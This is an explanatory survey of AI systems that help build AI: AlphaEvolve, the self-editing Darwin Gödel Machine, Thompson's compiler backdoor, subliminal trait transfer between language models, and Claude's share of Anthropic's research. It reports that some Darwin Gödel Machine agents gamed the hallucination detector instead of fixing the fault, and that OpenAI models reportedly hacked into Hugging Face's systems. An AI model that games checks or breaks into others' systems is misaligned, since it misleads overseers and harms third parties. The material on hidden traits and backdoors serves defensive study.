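Two systems from 2025 improved code used to train or run AI. They tested their changes, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required a proof that a change would help. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found faster code for training Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve uses. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code.

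### How AlphaEvolve searches

An engineer gives AlphaEvolve a working program, marks the blocks of code that it may change, and writes an evaluator, a function that runs any candidate program and returns a score. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the cycle that follows:

1. A script picks a parent program from a database, along with a few others that scored well.
2. The script puts these programs and their scores into a prompt and asks a Gemini model for an improvement.
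3. The model writes an edit, which consists of the lines to remove and the lines to put in their place.
4. The script applies the edit, and the evaluator runs and scores the new program.
5. The new program goes into the database, where later rounds can build on it.

Most of AlphaEvolve's suggestions came from the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash, with occasional better ones from the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro. AlphaEvolve first runs each candidate program through tests that need little computing. Only those that do well go on to the more demanding tests, which can take around 100 hours of computing per candidate. The database keeps a varied population of programs as well as the top scorers, because a mediocre program may contain an idea that proves useful later.

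DeepMind calls AlphaEvolve an agent, but it does one bounded job and leaves deployment to people, so it is closer to a tool in Karnofsky's sense or to one of Drexler's services.

### What it gained for Google

Google's data centres use a program called Borg to assign jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of memory may still have idle processors. AlphaEvolve found a formula of a few lines for ranking the machines that Borg has found able to run a job, so a bad formula could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to an unsuitable machine. Engineers tested the formula on recent workloads that the search hadn't used, then installed it everywhere. It recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, and had been in use for over a year when Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced the system.

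AlphaEvolve's most important result for self-improvement was speeding up a kernel, a small program that does one calculation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. It cuts each matrix into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrix's shape and the chip's memory. AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for choosing the size, using half of the matrix shapes that engineers had collected from the kernel's users. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

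These two figures imply that speeding up the kernel can save at most about 5% of training time, even if the kernel took no time at all. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 19% less time. For that to save 1% of the total, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of training time.

AlphaEvolve also removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips, though Novikov and colleagues note that another tool used later in the design process independently found the same improvement. It made one version of an attention kernel, the central calculation in a language model, 32% faster.

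### How far this is self-improvement

AlphaEvolve's work feeds back into AlphaEvolve itself. Gemini models proposed the tiling rule, which speeds up the training of later Gemini models, and those can take over proposing code. Better models improve AlphaEvolve's results, which were clearly worse when Novikov and colleagues used only a small model.

But the tiling rule only shortens training, by 1%. It doesn't change what the training computes, so the successor should come out much as it would have anyway. Engineers can use the saved time for more training, but 1% more makes very little difference. People also chose the kernel, wrote the evaluator and decided to install the result. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), a fall in training cost doesn't by itself show that a later model has absorbed an ability for which an earlier one needed outside support.

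AlphaEvolve does directly modify one part of itself, the instructions in its prompts. A language model can suggest instructions for future prompts, and these instructions evolve in a separate database. Switching this off made the system worse at finding new ways to multiply matrices.

### An agent that edits its own code

A coding agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that supplies the model with tools and instructions. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that rewrites its own program while the model stays fixed. The first version used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had only two tools, a command line and an editor that could show or overwrite only whole files.

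In each round of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a script chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents. OpenAI's o1, a separate model, reads the log of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code. The copy then takes a coding test. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

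The script gives each agent a weight and picks parents in proportion to it:

```
weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)
```

Here *a* is the share of tasks the agent solved and *n* is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent that solved 50% of the tasks and has nine such children gets a weight of 0.050. An agent that solved 20% and has no children gets 0.047, almost as much. The search therefore keeps choosing weaker agents that it has not explored. This was useful because the line leading to the best agent included two versions that scored lower than their parents.

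Over 80 rounds, the agents gave themselves an editor that could view selected lines and replace a piece of text. They also began to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. Zhang and colleagues tested the agents on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions of the system with one feature changed.

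| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Each change builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Each change builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row tests self-improvement by having the unimproved starting agent write all the changes. The SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, and letting improved agents do the editing added another 11. So self-modification helped, but most of the gain came from an ordinary search in which the adviser never got better. The similar gap on Polyglot probably isn't luck, since three runs of the full system there averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

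The Polyglot scores in the table overstate the improvement because they come from the same 50 tasks that the search used to select agents. On the whole benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7% and the starting agent scored 14.2%, nearly the same as in the table, so the gain was about a third smaller.

One SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for a run without self-modification or for one without the archive. Much of the money went on testing, which cost around $350 each time an agent attempted 60 tasks.

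The changes carried over to other models unevenly. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5% and the starting agent 19.0%. But with either Claude model, the best Polyglot agent, which the system had developed with OpenAI's o3-mini, scored only about one point higher than the starting agent. Zhang and colleagues took both results as evidence that the improvements are general, but the Polyglot result seems too weak to support that.

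### Raising the score without doing the task

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 had access to the official tests for a failed task when it suggested an improvement, so it could have cheated by having the answers written into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this.

The researchers did find cheating in a side experiment on hallucination. A model hallucinates when it makes things up, such as the output of a tool it never ran. The agent was supposed to modify itself to hallucinate less, but some versions raised their score by interfering with how the experiment detected hallucinations, without fixing the problem. The researchers noticed because the archive records every version and its ancestors, and they read the changes. The sandbox, the closed environment in which the agents ran, did not prevent this because the cheating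 did not involve leaving it.

Later projects stop the agent from altering the test. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), an agent that writes kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips has to pass an accuracy test that it can read but not change. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), a system called AIDE² keeps a rewrite of itself only after an evaluation that it can't see. An agent can still exploit whatever the test fails to measure, though this is harder if the test is hidden.

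### What each system may change

| | AlphaEvolve | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| May change | Blocks of code that an engineer has marked | The agent's own Python code |
| May not change | The evaluator and the rest of the program | The language model, the archive and the rule for choosing parents |
| Score | Whatever the evaluator measures, such as running time on real chips | Share of coding tasks solved |
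| People's part | Set the problem, check the winner and decide whether to use it | Set up the run and monitor it, without approving each change |

Neither system has a reviewer between rounds. This matters little for AlphaEvolve, because people can examine the final program before anything depends on it. The scheduling formula is short enough to read in a minute, which is partly why Google preferred it to a neural network. Each version of the Darwin Gödel Machine writes the next, so the system shares the weakness of Karnofsky's loop. The risk was limited because every agent ran in a sandbox with a time limit and nobody deployed the finished agents.

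Newer systems have already removed some of these limits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a successor called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

### Why a faster kernel is easy to check

A new kernel has to return the same numbers as the old one in less time, so one can check its output against the old kernel's and score it by its running time. The tiling rule was even easier to check, because it only decides how to divide the work and doesn't change the mathematical operation.

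Checking a kernel's output can take far less computation than producing it. Suppose a kernel returns *C* as the product of two matrices, *A* and *B*, each with 1,000 rows and columns. Computing the product again the usual way takes a billion multiplications. Instead, a program can choose a random column *r* of zeros and ones and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes about three million. A wrong answer passes at most half the time, so the chance that it passes 20 such checks is below one in a million. Chips round their results, so the program has to allow small differences.

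AlphaEvolve edited the code around the attention kernel directly, so Novikov and colleagues tested each change on random inputs during the search. Because such tests can miss rare cases, human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input, which they could do because "correct" had an exact meaning.

Suppose the engineers want to make a model "more helpful". They can't require the new model to give the same answers as the old one, since the purpose is to get different answers. They have to ask people, or another model, which answers are better. Those judges make random errors and share biases, perhaps towards long or confident answers.

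Random error alone can make the winning change look much better than it is. If the judges' errors are about as large as the real differences in quality among 1,000 candidate changes, only about half of the winner's apparent advantage will be real. If the errors are a tenth the size of the real differences, as they might be when measuring a kernel's running time, about 99% of the advantage will be real. More judges would reduce the random error, but not a bias that they all share. If they all favor confident answers, the search will find the change that makes the model sound most confident, and a larger search will find it more reliably.

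Coding benchmarks fall somewhere in between. A program checks whether the code passes, so the score is clear, but code can pass the tests without fixing the problem. AlphaEvolve's users can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to define, such as a program's simplicity.

Even an exact score may take a lot of work to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems and spent many months working out the unstated constraints and the scoring that would lead it to valid solutions. A program returns whatever satisfies the evaluator, and the experts often learned what they had left out only by looking at the results.

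### Later systems

A year after the announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. In two days, the system found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, which had previously taken people months. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. These successes are reported by Google DeepMind itself, and its account doesn't include failures.

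Other groups have built similar systems for kernels. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that Meta's kernels became 1.5 to 2 times as fast on production workloads and that development times fell from weeks to hours. In *SLAI T-Rex*, better tiling alone cut the time for a common matrix multiplication by 6.55%. *Waypoint* (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve, to look for quick tiling rules for ordinary processors, and scored them against the best tilings from a slower, exhaustive search.

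Outsiders can't reproduce the Gemini result because it depends on Google's own training system, but they can try the published mathematical and algorithmic problems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system that can run on freely available models, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. This suggests that the method works without Google's models or resources, at least on problems with exact scores.

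Newer self-editing agents have higher scores than the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* collects several of them:

- The Self-Improving Coding Agent, from about the same time, rose from 17% to 53% on a random selection of SWE-bench tasks.
- The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% on a set of 60 tasks.
- A 2026 system by Liu and colleagues reached 78.3% on a set of 60 tasks, using the newer model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

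These figures come from different models and often different tasks, so they don't show that self-editing has become more powerful. Moving the finished Darwin Gödel Machine agent to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, raised its score from 50.0% to 59.5% with no further self-editing.

The newer designs do address a weakness in the original. Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent better at coding tasks is also better at improving itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead estimates an agent's promise from how well all its descendants perform, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, so an agent with an average score can be a preferred parent if its descendants do well. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the agent learn from comparisons of one agent's attempts at several tasks, or of two agents' attempts at the same task, rather than only from a single failure.

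### Do the gains compound?

The best evidence that gains compound, with each improvement making the next one easier or larger, comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine. When the starting agent made all the changes, the gains tapered off early, while the full system was still progressing late in its run. Improved agents also seemed better at producing working successors. About 51% of the full system's new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent wrote them. But the figure was also 32.5% when agents modified themselves without an archive, so self-modification wasn't enough by itself. Zhang and colleagues left open whether the agents would keep improving in a longer run.

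Improvements to a single kernel seem to level off. Aster, another automated search system, worked on a kernel used in AlphaFold, starting from the best program of an earlier 94-round run on a slightly different setup. *Aster* (2026) reports that 70 more rounds brought the kernel's runtime to 1,114 microseconds, only 4% less than the rival system's best of 1,161. A developer can move on to other components, but ten further savings of 1% each would shorten Gemini's training by less than 10% in total. Google DeepMind gave no new figure for Gemini's training time in its 2026 update, so no public series of results shows whether its loop is speeding up.

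The Darwin Gödel Machine can also improve only so far while it uses the same language model. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting a future version rewrite its own training script and produce a new model. Each candidate would then need a training run before anyone could test it, which would cost far more than $350. The reviewers would also lose the method that exposed the cheating on hallucination, because they could read the changes to the script but not what the new model had learned from it.

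## Hidden traits passed to a successor: compilers and language models

The reviewers of the Darwin Gödel Machine caught its cheating by reading the code each version had written. With compilers, reading the code isn't always enough. A compiler, which turns source code into machine code, is itself a program that has to be compiled, and its developers normally compile it with the version they already have. Compilers have helped to build their successors in this way for decades.

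Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained the danger in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). Suppose someone alters a compiler so that it adds an unwanted feature to a certain program, and also adds the whole alteration to any new version of itself that it compiles. They can then delete the alteration from the source code. Readers of the source will find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the altered compiler will produce another altered compiler. Thompson concluded, in a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015), that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code. He added that his example could have been any program that handles other programs.

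### Building the compiler a second way

David A. Wheeler's remedy, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler from an independent source. Suppose engineers suspect a finished compiler, A. They have its source code and the source code of its parent, the compiler that supposedly built it. The method in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) then works like this:

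1. The engineers compile the parent's source code with the independent compiler. This gives them a working copy of the parent that the suspect compiler has never touched.
2. They use this copy to compile A's source code.
3. They compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

The copy made in step 1 won't match the official parent, because the independent compiler produces machine code differently. It may be twice as large and half as fast. But it was compiled from the same source code, so it should translate any program exactly as an honest parent would. The result of step 2 should therefore be identical to A.

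If the two differ, A may contain something that its source code doesn't account for, but the engineers have to rule out innocent causes, such as a compiler that writes the current date into every program. If they match, A corresponds to its source, unless the independent compiler has the same hidden alteration. The independent compiler doesn't have to be fast, or even trustworthy in general. Someone still has to read the source code to check that it is harmless, but a match makes reading it worthwhile.

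Wheeler supported the method with a formal proof and tried it on four compilers. One was GCC, a large compiler in industrial use, and another was a small compiler containing a malicious alteration.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Language models can also pass on traits that a reader wouldn't find in their output. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment, which they repeated with several animals:

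1. Researchers give a model, the teacher, a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's question) saying that it loves a certain animal. They then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A filter throws out every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. The researchers take a fresh copy of the original model, the student, and fine-tune it on about 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student never sees the teacher's system prompt.
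4. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

*'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026) reports that when the teacher favored owls, the student chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. The article's title comes from the advice of a student whose teacher had harmful tendencies, although that student's training data contained no reference to violence.

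Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning, and when the teacher's preference came from fine-tuning instead of a prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) includes a control in which a student trains on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt. The internal change associated with each animal stayed close to zero in this student, so training on number lists doesn't by itself produce the change.

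The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and student start from the same base model, with the same weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts). A student built on a different base model and trained on the same lists usually doesn't pick up the teacher's preference for owls.

### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Let θ₀ be the weights that teacher and student both start with, and let *d* be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. The teacher's weights are then θ₀ + *d*. For any input, let *J* be a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight, so the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *Jd*. If the student takes one small step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

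```
s = η Jᵀ J d
```

where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

```
s · d = η |J d|² ≥ 0
```

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher. If *d* was a training step that increased the teacher's preference for owls, then a small enough *s* won't reduce the student's preference for them and will usually increase it slightly. This holds even if the input has nothing to do with owls.

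Suppose a tiny model has three weights, *a*, *b* and *c*. Its preference for owls depends on *a*, and its output on a number task is *a* + *b*. Training raised the teacher's *a* by 0.1, so the teacher's output is 0.1 higher than the student's. Both weights affect the output equally, so gradient descent closes the gap by raising each of the student's by 0.05. The student now gives the same output as the teacher and has gained half of the teacher's increase in preference for owls. In a different model, the preference might depend on *c* instead. That model could learn to give the teacher's output without its preference for owls increasing.

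### From one step to many

The theorem covers one small step, but training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests whether the effect lasts, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that play no part in the teacher's training. The student starts with the same initial weights as the teacher, sees only random noise, and learns to copy the teacher's three spare outputs. Over 100 runs, the students recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

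On 78% of the training steps, learning to copy the spare outputs also pushed the students towards recognising digits. The push was tiny, averaging 0.0075 on a scale where 1 means the two kinds of learning change the weights in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. But when Kitkana and Arora removed this component from each step, the students copied the spare outputs just as well, while their accuracy on digits fell to 10%.

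*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traces the transfer to the layers that both sets of outputs share. From their analysis, they predict that more spare outputs will transmit more of the teacher's ability, and that random noise will work better than real images because it exercises every part of the shared layers.

Starting from the same weights as its teacher doesn't guarantee that a student will pick up the teacher's traits. Random noise and three spare outputs make an unusually good channel for passing them on. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, tested a more ordinary one. They trained networks to recognise both digits and clothing, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The students copied only the teacher's answers about digits. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, picked up almost none of the confusion.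 A narrow network of a simpler design picked up about 41% as much of the confusion as its teacher had, and wider ones picked up less. A quantum neural network picked up 95%. In their version of the noise experiment, transfer also weakened once the teacher's weights had moved far from the shared starting point.

### What the numbers carry

Blank and colleagues offer the best-supported explanation for language models. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour. The student learns a similar vector from the numbers the teacher outputs. When they removed the vector from the teacher but kept the prompt, the student acquired almost none of the trait. The student still acquired the trait when they used the vector without the prompt. Removing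 the vector from the finished student eliminated more than half of the behaviour, but not all of it.

This also explains why some traits don't spread. Steering the original model towards raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs didn't change its stated preferences, and students didn't learn those preferences either. Different models also represent the same idea differently. A vector that made one model's number lists easier to predict didn't help predict another's.

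An earlier explanation was "token entanglement", in which raising the probability of a word such as "owl" also raises the probability of certain numbers. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that entanglement contributes in the number experiment but isn't the main cause. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) adds that researchers have meant at least four things by a link between a word and a number, and that evidence for one doesn't establish the others.

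In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed a model's favourite animal without using a teacher model. They started with lists of uniformly random numbers and estimated how much each number would push the model towards naming a chosen animal, such as an elephant. They then trained the model on the same lists but skipped some of the numbers. The most effective numbers varied between models, and even between training runs that followed the same recipe, so a reviewer couldn't compile a general list of suspicious numbers. Long and Paulo call these results preliminary and aren't sure why the method works.

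### A fragile effect, and one that tests can miss

Researchers still dispute how seriously to take this effect for real successors. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a small add-on, whose size is set by its "rank". For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a rank-8 add-on has 64,000 numbers to train instead of 16 million. When the teacher loved wolves, students trained at rank 2 mentioned wolves in 1% of their replies. This rose to 50% at rank 32 and fell to 10% at rank 512, close to the original model's 8.9%. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, produced no effect. Blank and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning had no effect on preferences in three models.

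This is good evidence that the effect is fragile in the small, openly available models that outsiders can study. It isn't conclusive, because Cloud and colleagues got their strongest and most consistent results by fine-tuning OpenAI's models through its fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains them. The digit experiments also work without LoRA. Small changes in method can matter too. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that it appeared in Llama 3 models when researchers changed the training to make it more like learning a new system prompt.

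The system prompt also makes a large difference. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the model Qwen on the wolf-lover's numbers under different system prompts, then asked about animals under each of them. These are the shares of replies that mentioned wolves, at rank 8:

| Prompt during training | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with an empty prompt | Tested with the ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
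| "You are Qwen…" | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |
| Empty | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |

The ChatGPT prompt seems to encourage mentions of wolves slightly regardless of training, but that can't explain a rate of 97.9%. Nief and colleagues take this sensitivity to the prompt as a sign that the channel is unreliable. It can also mislead anyone who tests a successor. A tester who used the Qwen prompt on the student in the second row would find that it mentions wolves less often than an untrained model does, although the same student mentions them almost every time under another prompt.

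### When an oracle's answers train its successor

If a developer trains a successor on an oracle's answers, reading those answers may not reveal everything the successor will learn from them. A reviewer could confirm that every answer is correct and harmless and still miss a trait that lies in the choice between equally good answers. Part of Bengio's argument for his predictor is that serious harm would require wrong answers, but a trait could pass to the successor this way without any. His design leaves less room for such a trait than a chatbot does, because each question has only one correct probability and the oracle writes no text of its own.

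The oracle can pass on a trait without deceiving anyone. In the theorem, this happens because two sets of weights are similar, whether or not the oracle has any goals. Armstrong and O'Rorke's reward rules would not prevent this, because they only remove an oracle's reason to manipulate people.

A short list of permitted answers doesn't help much either. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that existing demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples. A need for that many would protect a developer who asks an oracle for ten designs a year, but not one who uses the oracle's answers as training data, since 10,000 choices from a list of 1,024 answers add up to 100,000 bits.

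The risk is highest when a company makes several versions from one base model and uses the answers of one to train the next. A trait could then last through many rounds, like the faults in Karnofsky's loop. The risk is much lower when the company trains each new base model from fresh random weights. The experiments with language models all fine-tuned existing models, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a model's text is part of the data used to train a new one from scratch.

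### Defences

Kitkana and Arora tested liminal training, which keeps the student's outputs close to the original model's early in training, then gradually relaxes this limit. An earlier study had found that liminal training suppressed the transfer of hidden traits in small language models. In the digit experiment it only delayed the transfer, and the students still reached 49% accuracy, compared with 55% without it. Removing the harmful component from each training step stopped the transfer completely, but the researchers could do this only because they knew which ability to look for.

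Other defences have the same limitation. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the changes a dataset would make to a model correlate with the teacher's steering vector. A developer might use this to check data before training on it, but would need a steering vector for each trait of concern. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) proposes a control that targets a trait's direction inside the model. These methods could be useful against known dangers, such as a tendency to give violent advice, but developers wouldn't think to check for an unfamiliar trait.

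Building the successor on a different base model can help keep out a hidden trait even if nobody knows what the trait is. Diverse double-compiling has the same advantage, because it also relies on an independent second source. Thompson's alteration survives only if each new compiler is built with an altered one, and a hidden preference spreads mainly between models with the same starting weights.

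The resemblance ends when engineers try to compare the results. A compiler's source code determines what the compiler should do, so two builds that haven't been tampered with must be identical. A language model has no equivalent of source code. If a developer trains two different base models on the same answers, their weights will differ everywhere, whether or not the answers carry a hidden trait. Changing the base may therefore block the trait without revealing whether there was one. It also doesn't protect against harmful advice that the answers openly contain, which a model with any starting weights can learn. Engineers can keep their compiler if it passes Wheeler's test, but a developer who changes the base has to give up the original one, which may have been the best available.

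A developer could instead train one successor on the oracle's own base and another on an independent base, then ask both the same questions and compare their behaviour. A trait that appeared only in the first would suggest hidden transmission, although the base might already have had it. Testing that base before training would help distinguish these two explanations. The comparison would require a second training run, and it could find only traits that show up in answers to the testers' questions, under the prompts they used.

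## Claude's part in building later Claude models

Developers already train new language models partly on the outputs of other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a safety report released with the two models in June, lists text from other models among their training data. Claude models also help build their successors by writing code for Anthropic, running experiments and reviewing proposed changes. The company has published unusually detailed figures on how much of this work they do.

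Claude is neither an oracle nor a tool in Karnofsky's sense. Anthropic describes agents that run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents, though each agent does a bounded job, rather like one of Drexler's services. People still choose the goal and decide whether to accept the result, which is what remains of the restriction to giving advice. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

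### How much of the work Claude does

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The company's leaders have estimated 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. The gap between the two figures used to be larger. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examines an earlier claim of 90% and puts the share of merged code at about 50% at the time.

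Counting lines doesn't show who did the thinking. An engineer may work out exactly what a function should do and have Claude type it, and Claude then gets the credit for every line. In September Anthropic published a measure that comes closer to this. It rates research and engineering work on a scale from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, describes the main levels:

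- **AL0:** AI plays no part.
- **AL3, "collaborates":** AI does large parts of the work under close human direction.
- **AL4, "leads":** AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- **AL5:** AI works with no person in the loop.

By August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work but didn't reach AL5 in any of it. At AL5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and test and deploy a solution without anyone's involvement.

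Anthropic based these figures on ratings that its own models made from Slack messages and other internal records. If Claude says in a record that it finished a job, but an engineer later had to redo it, another copy of Claude may rate that job too highly.

Anthropic's staff use Claude for some work that nobody would otherwise have done, so the 26% also doesn't mean that Claude now does a quarter of the work people used to do. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes for one class of error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Suppose people keep doing 100 units of work and Claude leads an extra 35 units. If the index counts all work equally, Claude's share is 35 out of 135, or 26%, even though people do as much work as before.

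### Is research going faster?

Estimates of how much Claude speeds up Anthropic's work depend heavily on what Anthropic measures. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the newest model as without AI. The June system card puts the gain for AI progress as a whole well short of a sustained doubling.

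Amdahl's law makes these figures compatible, because Anthropic found the gain mostly in carrying out engineering rather than in research judgement.

The doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress as a danger threshold. To check for this, the company combines many benchmark results into a single capability score. Mythos Preview, the previous best model, scored 158.9, clearly above the trend of earlier models. Mythos 5 scored 161.3, about as far above the trend. Anthropic argues that if each model's help were speeding up work on the next, Mythos 5 should have been further above it.

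The reasoning is sound, but the evidence is limited. It comes from comparing only two models, whose margins of error overlap (roughly 156 to 163 and 157 to 165), so a modest acceleration could easily go unnoticed. Anthropic also relies on internal productivity measures, most of which it keeps private for competitive reasons.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined Mythos 5 before its release and reached conclusions consistent with Anthropic's. It had been more critical of the company's February risk report on earlier models, concluding that the report didn't adequately support its claim about the risks of automated research (METR, 2026). METR considered the staff survey weak evidence because of its size and wording. It also said the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

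Anthropic has tested research judgement separately. It deliberately picked 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, then showed Claude only the earlier work and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. The best model of November 2025 scored 51%. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude might therefore help a researcher who is stuck, but a researcher who always followed its advice would often give up a better idea.

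Safety failures can also slow the work down. In an early September 2026 update on its own effort to automate research, OpenAI said it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked into the systems of the start-up Hugging Face, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

### Ten alignment failures

Agents should do better when people can state exactly what counts as success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried this on AI safety in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They did the work through a fellowship programme at Anthropic and published it in August 2026. Agents running on Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train other models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), power seeking, and complying with jailbreaks (prompts that disguise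 a harmful request).

The models in need of correction were small and openly available, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, the work went like this:

1. Four agents read the research literature and write a shared survey of methods.
2. Five automated researchers start work in parallel. Each chooses a method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects any method that trains on the test questions or copies a stronger model, and a second monitor rejects code that doesn't match the paper.
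4. The automated researcher trains the model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scores the trained model, and the result goes on a leaderboard that all five can read.

Each automated researcher repeats steps 2 to 5 for up to 48 hours.

Chen and colleagues chose three to five benchmarks for each failure. The score on a benchmark is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the training closed:

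```
closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)
```

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which drops sharply if a method makes little progress on one benchmark. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. If it closes none of the gap on the third, the geometric mean is zero.

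For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents. They also tested a leading method on a larger model and with Petri, a tool in which one model plays a difficult user over several turns and a judge model grades the replies.

According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved scores on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. This depended on people supplying several different benchmarks. When the agents had only one to aim at, their methods didn't generalise.

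The evidence that the corrected models kept their other abilities is weaker. A method failed the check only if the model's score on a general test fell by more than chance might explain. With 200 to 300 questions, that meant a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed, though they all made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out only a collapse, so a model that passes may still be less capable than before.

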